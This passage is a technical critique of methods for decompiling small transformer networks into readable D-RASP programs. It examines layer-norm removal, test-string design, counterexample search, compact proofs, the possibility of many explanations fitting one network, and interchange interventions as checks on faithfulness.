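| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

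The models without layer norm beat the originals here only because of the extra training. The XL model without layer norm gives the correct next token a probability about 2.5 per cent lower (as a geometric mean) than its counterpart in the third column, and longer training did not close this gap. On The Pile, a more varied collection of texts, the XL model's median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09 without layer norm, but its mean loss rose from 2.4 to 130 because the model was extremely overconfident on a few sequences.

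These results show that models closely related to GPT-2 can work without layer norm, but not that constants can replace layer norm in GPT-2 itself. The pipeline requires such a replacement because it keeps the network's weights fixed. Another measurement suggests how much layer norm matters in the original model. Researchers often estimate each attention head's direct contribution to the output by treating the final layer norm's scaling as fixed. The error in this estimate averaged 49 per cent of the size of the true effect in the original GPT-2 Small and was zero in the version without layer norm.

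One could retrain the five formal-language networks in the same way before decompiling them, but the resulting programs would describe the retrained networks. Baroni and colleagues say their altered models have internals similar to those of the originals, but they advise caution in using one as a stand-in for the other.

Baroni and colleagues have also narrowed their conclusion. In the 2025 version, they state that layer norm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they say only that it is not essential for comparable performance in these models. Their conference slides list as open questions whether the method works beyond GPT-2 XL and the Pythia models, and why removing layer norm is unstable.

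### Unsplit MLPs and special tokens

Huang and colleagues suggest that decompilation may also fail when an MLP can't be split. In their results, such MLPs made programs harder to read but did not prevent decompilation. The programs for the even-`a` language and for copying without repeated pairs each contained an unsplit MLP, and both passed.

Gaps in the library had a similar effect. In the two-layer program for copying backwards, several learned matrices look much like primitives, but the pipeline could replace only one. Huang and colleagues suggest that special tokens may be the reason. The task shows why they need unusual treatment. For the input BOS 14 23 6 SEP, the network must write 6 23 14. The program finds earlier occurrences of the current token and outputs the token recorded there, which is normally the one that came just before. After SEP, however, every position records SEP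 instead:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | SEP | 6 | 23 | 14 |
| recorded | BOS | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | SEP | SEP | SEP |

When the current token is 23, the search finds positions 3 and 7, which hold 14 and SEP, and the program outputs 14. If position 7 had recorded its real predecessor, the search would have returned 14 and 6 in equal shares. At the final 14, the search finds only BOS and SEP, and a learned projection turns these into EOS. Copying forwards doesn't need this rule, because the program then looks for a position that comes after the current token, and nothing has been written after that token yet.

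No single primitive records the preceding token at positions before SEP and SEP itself at positions after it. The program therefore keeps the learned matrices for this operation, which makes the program harder to read but hardly affects its agreement with the network.

### Shorter strings and earlier checkpoints

A network that fails on long strings may behave erratically on them, which could hide a simple algorithm it uses on short ones. To test this, Huang and colleagues chose six networks that were right on at least 99.4 per cent of strings of up to 50 tokens. Five got every string of more than 100 tokens wrong, and the sixth got about half right. The researchers then repeated the pruning and measured match accuracy only on strings of up to 50 tokens.

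Three of the six networks now passed. Their programs stop matching the networks on longer strings, so they do not explain why the networks fail there. Huang and colleagues report that layer norm begins to play an important role at those lengths. For the other three networks, match accuracy stayed close to zero once the layer norms had constants. The test contained no long strings and the networks were almost always right, so erratic behaviour on long strings can't explain these mismatches.

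Checkpoints from training show when networks become decompilable. The table includes the later checkpoints for two copying tasks.

| Task | Training steps | Accuracy by length | Decompiled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no repeated token | 1,300 | 99.4, 93.7, 50.8% | no |
| | 1,400 | 99.9, 99.2, 81.0% | no |
| | final | 100.0, 100.0, 99.1% | yes |
| no repeated pair | 2,100 | 96.9, 85.3, 44.3% | no |
| | 2,200 | 99.2, 95.2, 74.2% | no |
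| | 3,300 | 100.0, 99.9, 99.8% | yes |
| | final | 100.0, 100.0, 99.7% | yes |

Neither network could be decompiled until it was nearly perfect on the training lengths. The networks may have learned a simple algorithm only at the end, or they may have had one earlier in a form that still relied on layer norm. Huang and colleagues conclude only that layer norm plays a significant role until then. They saved a checkpoint when accuracy in one of the length ranges had risen by more than 25 percentage points since the previous checkpoint, so the checkpoints do not show whether the change was sudden.

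### Ten random starts

The main results may also make the link with generalisation look tidier than it is, because Huang and colleagues selected the networks. For each task they trained networks with every combination of three depths, three numbers of heads, three widths, two learning rates and two dropout rates, 108 in all, and kept the one that generalised best. In a separate experiment, they fixed these settings for each of the eight algorithmic tasks and trained ten networks from different random starting points. Five of the tasks gave these results:

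| Task | Decompiled, out of 10 | Generalised, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| binary majority | 10 | 10 |
| three interleaved majorities | 2 | 0 |
| copying, no repeated pair | 7 | 10 |
| copying backwards | 9 | 8 |

Across the last three tasks, 18 of the 30 networks generalised and 18 were decompiled, but they were not the same 18. On interleaved majorities, the pipeline decompiled two networks that did not generalise, and on copying backwards it decompiled at least one more. On copying without repeated pairs, three networks generalised but yielded no program. The two results therefore differ for at least six of the 30 networks, three in each direction.

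Bakalova writes that models which do not generalise "cannot be decompiled". The table shows exceptions, though they may be borderline cases. Generalisation depends only on the longest strings, whereas match accuracy covers all lengths. A network that is right on 100, 98 and 85 per cent of strings in the three length ranges does not count as generalising, but a perfect program would match it on 94 per cent of strings. The three failures on copying without repeated pairs are harder to explain this way, because a perfect program would match any network that is accurate at all lengths.

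### Does failure mean that there is no short program?

Huang and colleagues argue that when decompilation fails, the usual reason is that the network has no concise algorithm to extract. Such a network may have learned shortcuts that work only up to the lengths it saw in training. They therefore see failure on these networks as "an interesting scientific insight about transformers" and not as a fault in the method. But a network may also contain a short algorithm that the pipeline misses because of the library, the language or the optimiser.

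The library can't have caused these failures, because the pipeline uses it only after pruning, and these networks had already failed at the first stage.

The language plays a part, even though D-RASP can express layer norm. An element-wise operation can be any function of the variables at one position, so it can divide by the standard deviation. Leaving out biases, each layer of a four-head network would need one line for the first layer norm, four select lines, four aggregate lines, and one line for the second layer norm and the MLP. With three more lines at the end, a four-layer network would have an exact program of 43 lines. It would be unreadable because almost every variable would be a vector in the network's unlabelled coordinates. Short programs of this kind always exist, but the pipeline searches for a short program whose variables stand for tokens and positions, and sometimes fails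 to find one.

The optimiser found a three-line program in a network whose full translation has 16 million lines, so it can search very large spaces when the layer norms can be made linear. For some networks where they can't, match accuracy stayed low even when the penalty rewarded keeping connections. The cause must then be the constants used to make the layer norms linear, or the way the pipeline fits them, rather than cutting too many connections. In GPT-2, removing layer norms one at a time with retraining worked and removing them all at once did not, so the method of removal matters.

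Huang and colleagues reply that the condition on layer norm is a minor limitation in practice, because it tends to hold for networks that generalise, which are the ones expected to contain short programs. In their conference slides, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues say the condition holds empirically for such networks. In the main results, it holds for 22 of the 27 networks that generalise. The other five generalise perfectly, so by the same reasoning they should also contain short programs, but the reply doesn't cover them. In the paper, Huang and colleagues concede that the method may miss a short algorithm when layer norm can't be linearised, but they describe this as uncommon.

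The experiment with the original layer norms is the best evidence for the reply. If layer norm had been hiding simple algorithms, most of the graphs should have become sparse once it was restored, but they did not. However, this experiment used the same pruning method, and a dense graph can also result from a simple algorithm spread over many components. Running the pipeline on networks with layer norm that were built to contain a known short program would show how often the pipeline misses such a program. The published tests use only networks trained in the ordinary way.

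## Do sampled test inputs find the disagreements that matter?

Huang and colleagues average match accuracy over random strings, so the common kinds of string contribute most to the result. Even with no sampling error, a program could pass this test with 99 per cent match accuracy yet disagree with the network on every string of a rare kind that makes up 1 per cent of the test strings.

Random sampling almost never produces some kinds of string. In binary majority, the inputs are random bits, and only about one in a billion sequences of 100 random bits contains 80 or more copies of the same bit, so the long test strings are all fairly even mixtures. For the task of deciding whether the number of 1s is even, Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by making every number of 1s equally likely.

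The sorting program might also stop early when a list has a large gap between one number and the next larger one. Its selector gives the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and the scores fall as the gap grows. When no larger number is left, attention spreads over many positions, and the next operation turns this spread into EOS. The same could happen after a large gap if the next number gets too little attention. The network itself was right on only 97.8 per cent of inputs of up to 50 tokens but on 100.0 per cent of longer ones, perhaps because short lists have larger gaps. A long list with a large gap would be a harder test, because attention is divided among more numbers. But if a list contains 50 of the 150 possible numbers, chosen at random, the chance that it skips 50 numbers in a row is less than one in six million.

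### Longer brackets and harder flip-flops

The program for brackets up to depth 2 matches its network perfectly on the random test strings, but its selector gives opening and closing brackets different weights. Suppose that a string contains k complete pairs and d brackets that are still open. With equal weights, the program can subtract one count from the other and get d. With unequal weights, later lines have to correct the counts first, and a small error in the correction grows with the length of the string. If each closing bracket counts as 0.995 after the correction, the result is

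```
(k + d)  −  0.995 k   =   d  +  0.005 k
```

A string of 150 tokens has at most 75 pairs, so the error is at most 0.375 and rounding still gives the right depth. At 200 tokens the error can reach 0.5, so rounding is no longer reliable. The 0.995 is an invented figure. Huang and colleagues note that the real program still works despite the unequal weights on strings of up to 150 tokens. They also cite Wen and colleagues (2023), who found that transformers can recognise nested brackets with unbalanced attention, though this may eventually reduce their performance on much longer strings.

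Tests on longer inputs could compare the program and the network only up to the network's maximum length. The program doesn't use `pos`, so it would still produce outputs beyond that length, but there would be no network outputs to check them against.

The flip-flop language, in which the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0, shows that unusual strings can matter within the length range too. Its network scored perfectly, although transformers are known to have trouble with this language. Huang and colleagues suggest that their test may have been too easy because, unlike Liu and colleagues in 2023, they did not design a set of hard strings. For example, a long run of 2s puts the symbol to be recalled far back in the string, but if all three symbols are equally likely, the last ten symbols are all 2s at only one position in 59,049. The pipeline could not decompile this network, so the example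 concerns the network's task accuracy, but the same strings would be just as easy a test for a decompiled program.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, measured how agreement changes when the test strings differ from the training strings. They trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the opening bracket that it belongs to. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners, using these test sets:

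| Test set | How it differs from training | Accuracy of the original network |
|---|---|---|
| familiar patterns | same order of opening and closing brackets, other bracket types | 100% |
| new patterns | new order, same maximum depth | almost 100% |
| deeper nesting | more than ten levels | about 75% |

They then simplified the attention in the second layer in three ways. The first uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to keep only the few directions in which the queries and keys vary most. The second sorts the queries and keys into clusters and replaces each one with the centre of its cluster. Both use vectors from 1,000 training strings. The third, one-hot attention, needs no data and puts all the weight on the position with the highest score.

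With only four SVD directions, the simplified network matched nearly 100 per cent of the original's predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns it often differed from the original, which was still almost always right. Clustering gave similar results. With eight directions, the simplified network failed at nesting depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. One-hot attention was a good substitute on familiar and new patterns, but on deeper nesting it diverged from the original and was slightly more accurate. An analyst would have underestimated how well the network generalises by relying on SVD, and overestimated it by relying on one-hot attention.

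Friedman and colleagues offer an explanation for the SVD results. The second layer finds the right opening bracket by comparing depths. The strongest directions represent coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and these are enough for most familiar strings. Finer differences in depth account for less of the variation, so SVD drops them, but the network needs them for unfamiliar strings.

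The researchers repeated the SVD test on networks with four layers and four heads per layer, which predict the next character of code. They had trained these networks only on Java functions with at most three levels of brackets. When they simplified one head at a time, the predictions changed more often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. For one head, which seems to be an induction head like the one in the copying program, keeping 16 of 64 dimensions reduced agreement with the original network on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. These figures include only characters that the original network predicted correctly.

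D-RASP programs contain some of the same simplifications. Multiplying a library matrix by 10,000 usually produces one-hot attention, and the pipeline fits constants and replacement functions to sampled strings. Some of those strings are longer than any in training, but length is the only property the pipeline varies in this way, so a program could still depend on another property of the samples, such as an even mixture of symbols.

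### Searching for counterexamples

Instead of fixing the test strings in advance, a search can use the candidate program to decide what to try next. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, developed such a method before they introduced RASP. Their networks read a string one symbol at a time, update an internal state, and finally accept or reject the string. The method turns each network into a finite automaton, which does the same with a limited number of states. It is based on L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, and works as follows:

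1. L\* has the network classify selected strings and builds the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
2. The method builds a second automaton by dividing the network's possible internal states into regions and treating each region as one state. At the start there is only one region.
3. It compares the two automata. If they disagree on a string, the network classifies that string.
4. If the L\* automaton was wrong, the string is a counterexample, and L\* uses it to build a better automaton. If the second automaton was wrong, the method splits one of its regions.
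5. The comparison starts again, until the two automata agree or time runs out.

Every counterexample is a real disagreement, because the network has classified it. But when the two automata agree, both may still differ from the network.

One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. In 1.6 seconds, the search found that it also accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. The search found two more wrongly accepted strings, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`, about as quickly. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The method never produced a good automaton for this network. The last one had 134 states and was little better than chance on the training strings, so the network had probably learned something much more complicated than the intended rule.

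Weiss and colleagues also compared the two kinds of search on networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses with lower-case letters in between. The GRU and the LSTM are two common types of recurrent network. Agreement here is between automaton and network, on the network's training strings:

| Network | Search | Agreement | Deepest nesting the automaton handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | two automata | 99.98% | 8 |
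| GRU | random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | two automata | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

Each counterexample typically added one more level of nesting to the automaton. Random sampling rarely finds such strings. With 28 possible symbols, the chance that eight random symbols spell `(((())))` is one in 378 billion. The guided search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although the GRU had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly.

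A transformer can attend to every earlier position and has no single state that it passes from one token to the next, so splitting states into regions would not work in the same way. The rest of the loop would still work, with a D-RASP program in place of the automaton and each suspicious string run through the network to check it. One could also use the program and the pruning record to search for strings on which the program's two highest logits are almost equal, or on which the removed connections would have contributed most.

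### The worst inputs for a circuit

A simpler way to find large disagreements is to draw a large sample and examine the worst cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) does this for three published circuits. Two are from GPT-2 small, one for the indirect-object sentences and one for the later-year sentences. The third is from a four-layer model and outputs the name of the next undescribed parameter in a Python function's documentation.

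As in other circuit tests, the components outside the circuit take their values from a second input. In the original tests, this input closely resembled the first. For the indirect-object sentences, only the names differed. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used such matched pairs but also allowed any two inputs of the same task to form a pair. For each condition they calculated the KL divergence between model and circuit on a million pairs:

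| Circuit | Pairs | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| indirect object | matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| | any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python parameter | matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| | any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| later year | matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| | any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

On matched pairs, the indirect-object circuit's average disagreement with the model is low, but its worst case is 15 standard deviations above that average. The worst inputs look harmless. Given a sentence in which Stephen and Jacob have fun at the house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone, the model predicts Stephen, but the circuit predicts Jacob with high confidence. Many of the worst sentences involve a kiss or a necklace, and Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. The test sentences mention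 only eight objects, so sentences with other objects could be worse.

The later-year circuit had no comparable failures. Its largest divergences occur when the year in the first sentence is late in the century, such as 1694, and the year in the second is very early, such as 1601. The first sentence then has few possible two-digit endings, while the second allows almost all of them, so one could have predicted the problem.

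They also calculated how many samples such a test needs. With 1,049 independent samples, there is a 95 per cent probability that at least six come from the 1 per cent of inputs with the largest divergence. The sixth-largest sampled divergence is then an upper limit for the other 99 per cent of inputs, but the divergence in the top 1 per cent can be arbitrarily large.

For D-RASP programs, KL divergence would be a poor way to rank the inputs, since the factor of 10,000 makes many programs far more confident than their networks. It would be better to rank them by how much higher the network's logit is for its own answer than for the program's. Strings for which these two logits are nearly equal would then come last. Sorting the mismatches by length, symbol frequencies or gaps could reveal a pattern, as sorting by object did for the indirect-object circuit.

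### Proof instead of sampling

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers with no MLP that find the largest of K numbers. A program called a verifier takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach.

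Testing every input would also be a proof, and it would give the exact accuracy, but the computation required grows quickly. Four numbers between 0 and 63 can form 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. An explanation of the network can reduce the work. Suppose the explanation is that the last position attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. A simplified verifier could then group inputs that share the same last number and the same largest number, giving only 2,080 groups. For each group, it assumes that the other numbers draw away as much attention as any numbers could and favour a wrong answer as strongly as any could. If the network would still answer correctly, it is correct on every input in the group. The verifier counts all other groups as wrong.

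The resulting bound is usually lower than the true accuracy. The number that draws away the most attention may differ from the one that most favours a wrong answer, so the verifier may have assumed a combination that never occurs. If the explanation is accurate, the parts it leaves out have little effect, and the bound stays close to the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest grading an explanation by how tight the bound is. They also found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of a network leads to shorter proofs.

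The main obstacle Gross and colleagues found is that small errors with no known pattern add up. If an explanation leaves out ten effects of up to 0.1 each, a proof must allow for a total of 1.0, though with random signs they would typically add up to only about 0.3. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst-case guarantee with a weaker one about typical cases. They also could not shorten much of the part of the proof about what a head writes to the output. They leave networks with MLPs or layer norm to future work, and the networks that Huang and colleagues decompile have both.

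*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a test for any causal explanation of a network, and lists later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) under the same approach. A D-RASP program could serve as the explanation. The proof would then give a lower bound on the network's task accuracy, which would also be a lower bound on match accuracy if the program is always right.

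A few tasks have few enough inputs to test exhaustively, so they don't need a proof. The even-`a` language, for example, contains only one string of each even length, so it has 75 non-empty strings of up to 150 letters. Researchers could compare the program and the network on all 75, at every starting position the network allows.

### A stronger test set for a decompiled program

Random strings should remain part of the test because they show how often program and network agree under ordinary conditions. The other strings should depend on the task and on what the program does:

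| Test strings | Example | Error they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| all short strings | the 65,534 binary strings of up to 15 bits | a wrong rule for special tokens |
| uneven mixtures | 100 bits with at least 80 1s | a replacement function that fits only even mixtures |
| unusual distances | a long list with one large gap, or a long run of 2s | attention that spreads too widely |
| the longest possible strings | `ab` repeated up to the network's maximum length | a counting error that grows with length |
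| close decisions | strings for which the program's top two logits are almost equal | a threshold in slightly the wrong place |

The program also implies how the network's outputs on two related strings should compare. The three-line program for the most frequent letter ignores the order of the letters, so shuffling them can't change its answer. If shuffling changes the network's answer, the program must be wrong about the network on at least one of the two strings. The sorting program likewise ignores the order of the original list. For copying without repeated tokens, replacing 14 with an unused number such as 50 throughout the input should make the same replacement in the output and change nothing else. These tests can be run without knowing the correct answers, and they check directly whether the network uses something that pruning removed.

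Researchers should report match accuracy separately for each kind of string, since an average would again hide failures on the rare ones. They could also add the counterexamples they find to the strings used for pruning, much as L\* uses each counterexample to improve its automaton. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose something similar for finding circuits. Researchers should then keep at least one kind of string out of pruning, so that the final test includes a change the program was not fitted to.

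## Can a program agree with the network and still misdescribe how it works?

A program could agree with the network on every valid input and still work differently. For example, the published seven-line program for copying a string without repeated tokens searches the original string for the current token and outputs the token that follows it. An alternative program finds the next token by position instead. If the network has written two tokens since SEP, the alternative outputs the third token of the string. D-RASP can express this program too, because an element-wise operation can combine the current position with those of BOS and SEP. Both programs are correct on every valid input up to the network's maximum length, so they have the same match accuracy for any network.

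### Two programs for one copying task

Huang and colleagues extracted two different programs, at two stages of training, from the network that copies strings of numbers from 0 to 15. No pair of adjacent numbers repeats within a string, but single numbers may, so the network has to search the original string for the last two numbers it wrote, as a pair. For example, if it is copying 3 7 3 5 and has written 3 7 3, the number 3 is followed by both 7 and 5 in the original, but the pair 7 3 is followed only by 5.

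Both programs record the two preceding tokens at every position. The last two rows show how the program from the 3,300-step checkpoint then searches from position 9, where the current token is 3 and the one before it is 7:

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 | SEP | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| one before | BOS | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 | SEP | 3 | 7 |
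| two before | – | BOS | 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 | SEP | 3 |
| one before is 3 | | yes | | yes | | | yes | |
| two before is 7 | | | | yes | | | | |

One selector raises the score of each position marked "yes" in the fourth row, and another raises the score of the one marked "yes" in the fifth. The program adds the two scores, so position 5 has the highest total and the output is 5. The finished network's program instead combines the three tokens at each position into one code, such as 7-3-5 at position 5. It searches for a code that begins with 7-3, retrieves the whole code, and outputs its last token.

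The bounds on match accuracy show how well each program would agree with the other program's network. Both networks are right on about 99.9 per cent of strings, averaged over the three length ranges, and the programs' task accuracies are 0.99 and 0.92.

| | Network after 3,300 steps | Finished network |
|---|---|---|
| program from 3,300 steps | 99% (measured) | 98.4–99.6% (calculated) |
| program from the finished network | 91.4–92.6% (calculated) | 91% (measured) |

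So the earlier program agrees better with the finished network than the finished network's own program does. Anyone who selected programs by match accuracy alone would choose the earlier one for both networks.

The reason to prefer the other program comes from inside the network. The pipeline could split the MLPs at the checkpoint but not at the end of training, and Huang and colleagues conclude that training after the checkpoint gave the MLPs a larger role.

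The finished network may still add two scores. Its selector compares every possible three-token code with every other, and the matrix could give half the full score to a code that matches only one of the two tokens. The program would then do the same matching as the earlier one, but with the tokens stored differently. Comparing the matrix entries for half matches and full matches would settle whether the network adds scores. Testing an invalid input, in which the copy so far ends with a pair that the original string doesn't contain, might also settle it, because the additive program then falls back on half matches. Match accuracy never covers this case, because the network always receives a correct copy so far.

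### How many explanations fit one network?

Nested brackets are another example. The textbook method keeps the open brackets in a stack and compares each closing bracket with the one on top. Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers on brackets of several types and found that their attention patterns usually did not look like a stack. They also proved that, when the first layer is of a particularly simple kind, such a network can predict optimally on strings of any length if and only if its attention patterns are balanced, which means roughly that an opening bracket and its partner cancel each other out. Many patterns are balanced, and most of them look nothing like a stack.

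They criticize "myopic" methods, which examine one component at a time. This criticism applies less to a D-RASP program because the program covers the whole path from input to output. For example, the unequal attention weights in the program for brackets up to depth 2 look wrong only when read without the program's later lines.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many complete explanations a network can have. They chose networks small enough to check exhaustively. One has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

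A search starting from circuits found 85 parts of the network that each compute XOR perfectly on their own. The neurons in each part can be read as logic gates in 536 ways on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations. A search starting from algorithms tried only two candidates and found 159 places where the network's internal values followed one of them perfectly. Most of these explanations contradict one another about which gates the network uses or where.

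As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found from circuits grew from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amounts of noise that the researchers added, so matching the network on them rules out very few explanations. Matching a network on strings of 150 tokens is a much stricter test.

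The number of D-RASP programs that would pass that test for a given network is unknown. The similarity between pruning runs shows only that the method tends to reach the same answer, and there may be others it never reaches. An exhaustive count, like the one by Méloux and colleagues, might be feasible for the smallest networks, such as the one-layer, one-head network for binary majority.

Redundancy makes the problem worse. If two heads store the same information and either would be enough, the penalty on connections leads the pipeline to remove one, and the program doesn't show that the network had both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and describes it as the main weakness of tests that remove components. The one-layer counting program is close to this case. Two of its heads look up nearly the same number, and Huang and colleagues suggest that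 each compensates for the other's imperfections. Pruning kept both, presumably because neither was accurate enough alone. A simple check for hidden backups is to disable a head that the program uses while leaving the rest of the original network intact. If the answers don't change, the network has another way to produce them.

### Could fitting create the agreement?

The pipeline also trains or fits many numbers, and these might produce agreement that has little to do with the network's own mechanism. They differ greatly in how much they could add:

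| Fitted part | Size | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| replacement constants and biases | one vector each | a preference that is the same for every input |
| layer-norm constants | one number each | a change of scale |
| key-only selectors | one vector each | attention to certain keys, whatever the query |
| refitted MLPs | a small network each | any function of one variable |
| linear maps after a named function | thousands of numbers or more | a separate output for every token |
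| remaining select and project matrices | up to millions of numbers | any rule for pairs of entries |

The constants in the first two rows can't distinguish one input from another, so they can't carry out a missing step of the algorithm. The last three rows allow far more adjustment. In the program with three-token codes, the selector matrix has about 16.8 million entries (4,096 × 4,096) for the numbers alone, while a GPT-2-style network of this size has about 1.6 million weights. Those weights initially determine every entry, but the pipeline can then adjust each one separately, using the correct answers as its target.

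One test for this problem is to apply the same method to an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately left out the correction for testing thousands of regions at once. The paper repeats the exercise with an untrained version of the language model BERT. A simple classifier used the model's internal values for 300 sentences from film reviews to predict, better than chance, whether a sentence was positive. The model had learned nothing about sentiment, but its random values preserved enough information about the words for the classifier to use.

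The same paper cites Sutter and colleagues (2025), who showed that methods that match a network's internal states to the variables of an algorithm can also find an algorithm in a random network. This is possible because different inputs nearly always produce different internal states, even in a random network. If the mapping from states to variables can be any function, it can compute each variable itself, and the network only needs to keep the inputs distinct.

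For a D-RASP program, a suitable control would keep the list of operations but take the starting matrices and MLPs from an untrained network. The pipeline would then fit everything as usual and compare the result with the trained network's answers. If this program also passed the 90 per cent threshold, the agreement would come from the fitting and the choice of operations, with little contribution from the trained weights. Twenty random networks would be enough for a basic statistical test, because the chance of the real program beating all twenty by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. A milder control would randomise only one head or layer. Huang and colleagues report no such control.

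Fitting doesn't guarantee that the pipeline will find a program. It found none for the copying network after 1,400 training steps, although a correct program would have passed. But this network failed in the first pruning stage, when the pipeline fits only constants, so its failure isn't evidence about the later stages with refitted MLPs and adjustable matrices.

A defender of the pipeline can reply that its programs start from the network's own weights, and the size of the adjustments supports this. If Huang and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser here, as they did to train the networks, 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 would move each entry by only a few tenths. The selectors in the rounded version of the copying program have entries of 100 to 300. Such small adjustments could not have created them, so the pattern must already have been in the matrices that the pipeline computed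 from the network. Smaller entries, such as those that correct a logit slightly, could depend much more on the adjustment.

The small size of the library also supports the reply. There are at most 100 possible pairs of primitives for a selector, so a wrong pair is unlikely to match thousands of long strings by luck. But only 34 per cent of the select operations, 30 per cent of the project operations and 19 per cent of the MLP operations in the published programs come from the library. For the other operations, the argument has to rest on the weights.

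Similar programs from different networks are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they seem. Huang and colleagues compared the matrices in programs from networks that had different random starting points but the same pruned graph. The average correlation was 1.00 for binary majority, 0.96 for sorting, 0.94 for copying without repeated tokens and 0.67 for copying backwards. The networks may have learned the same thing, but adjusting all the matrices towards the same correct answers would also make the matrices more alike.

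This hardly affects the copying program made of primitives, because its only learned part is a bias towards EOS. Fitting therefore can't explain why it agrees with the network on 94 per cent of strings. But the program no longer contains any of the network's selector weights, so ruling out the rival program that counts positions requires looking inside the network as well as comparing outputs.

### Swapping a stored token

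An interchange intervention takes an internal value from one run and inserts it into another. Geiger and colleagues developed the method to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. It has four steps:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source, and a variable of the program.
2. Run the program on the base, but give the variable the value it has on the source.
3. Run the network on the base, and make the same replacement in the part of the network that is supposed to hold the variable.
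4. Compare the two outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the program and the network give the same output. Huang and colleagues do not report this test, but the copying program can illustrate it. The test would swap the variable a1, which stores the preceding token at each position. In the network, the output of the first-layer head should hold that token.

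| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | SEP | 14 | 23 |
| a1 on the base | BOS | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | SEP | 14 |
| source | BOS | 14 | 6 | 23 | 9 | SEP | 14 | 6 |
| a1 on the source | BOS | BOS | 14 | 6 | 23 | 9 | SEP | 14 |
| a1 after the swap | BOS | BOS | 14 | **6** | **23** | 9 | SEP | 14 |

Normally, the program searches a1 for the current token, 23, finds it at position 4 and outputs the token there, 6. The swap changes a1 at positions 4 and 5 but not the base tokens. The search now ends at position 5, so the program outputs 9. To make the same swap in the network, one would record the head's output at positions 4 and 5 during the source run and insert it at those positions during the base run. Using the same positions keeps any positional information in the head's output unchanged.

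The rival program never uses the preceding token, so it would still output 6, the third token of the string. If the network switches to 9, the rival program is wrong. If the network stays at 6, either the published program is wrong or the network has a second copy of the information elsewhere. Any other result would suggest that the head's output contains more than the preceding token.

Most random swaps would not change the program's prediction. For instance, replacing the 14 at position 3 with another number does not affect a search for 23. A network that ignored a1 would pass all these trials, so researchers should report the score separately for swaps that change the program's prediction. The other trials are still useful because they can show that the network uses a stored token where the program does not.

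D-RASP has an advantage here over methods that have to search for the right mapping, because the exact rewriting already specifies how each variable appears in the residual stream. Someone could therefore subtract a variable's base value and add its source value without training anything, which avoids the flexible mappings that Sutter and colleagues warn about. The mapping is less reliable for variables that come out of an MLP, because the pipeline fits the matrix that connects them to the residual stream.

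Even a perfect score would not prove that the program is the only correct description. All 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found in the XOR network had perfect interchange accuracy. But each added trial is another condition an explanation has to meet, so more trials can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends interchange interventions for this reason and notes that they distinguish between explanations better than removing components does.

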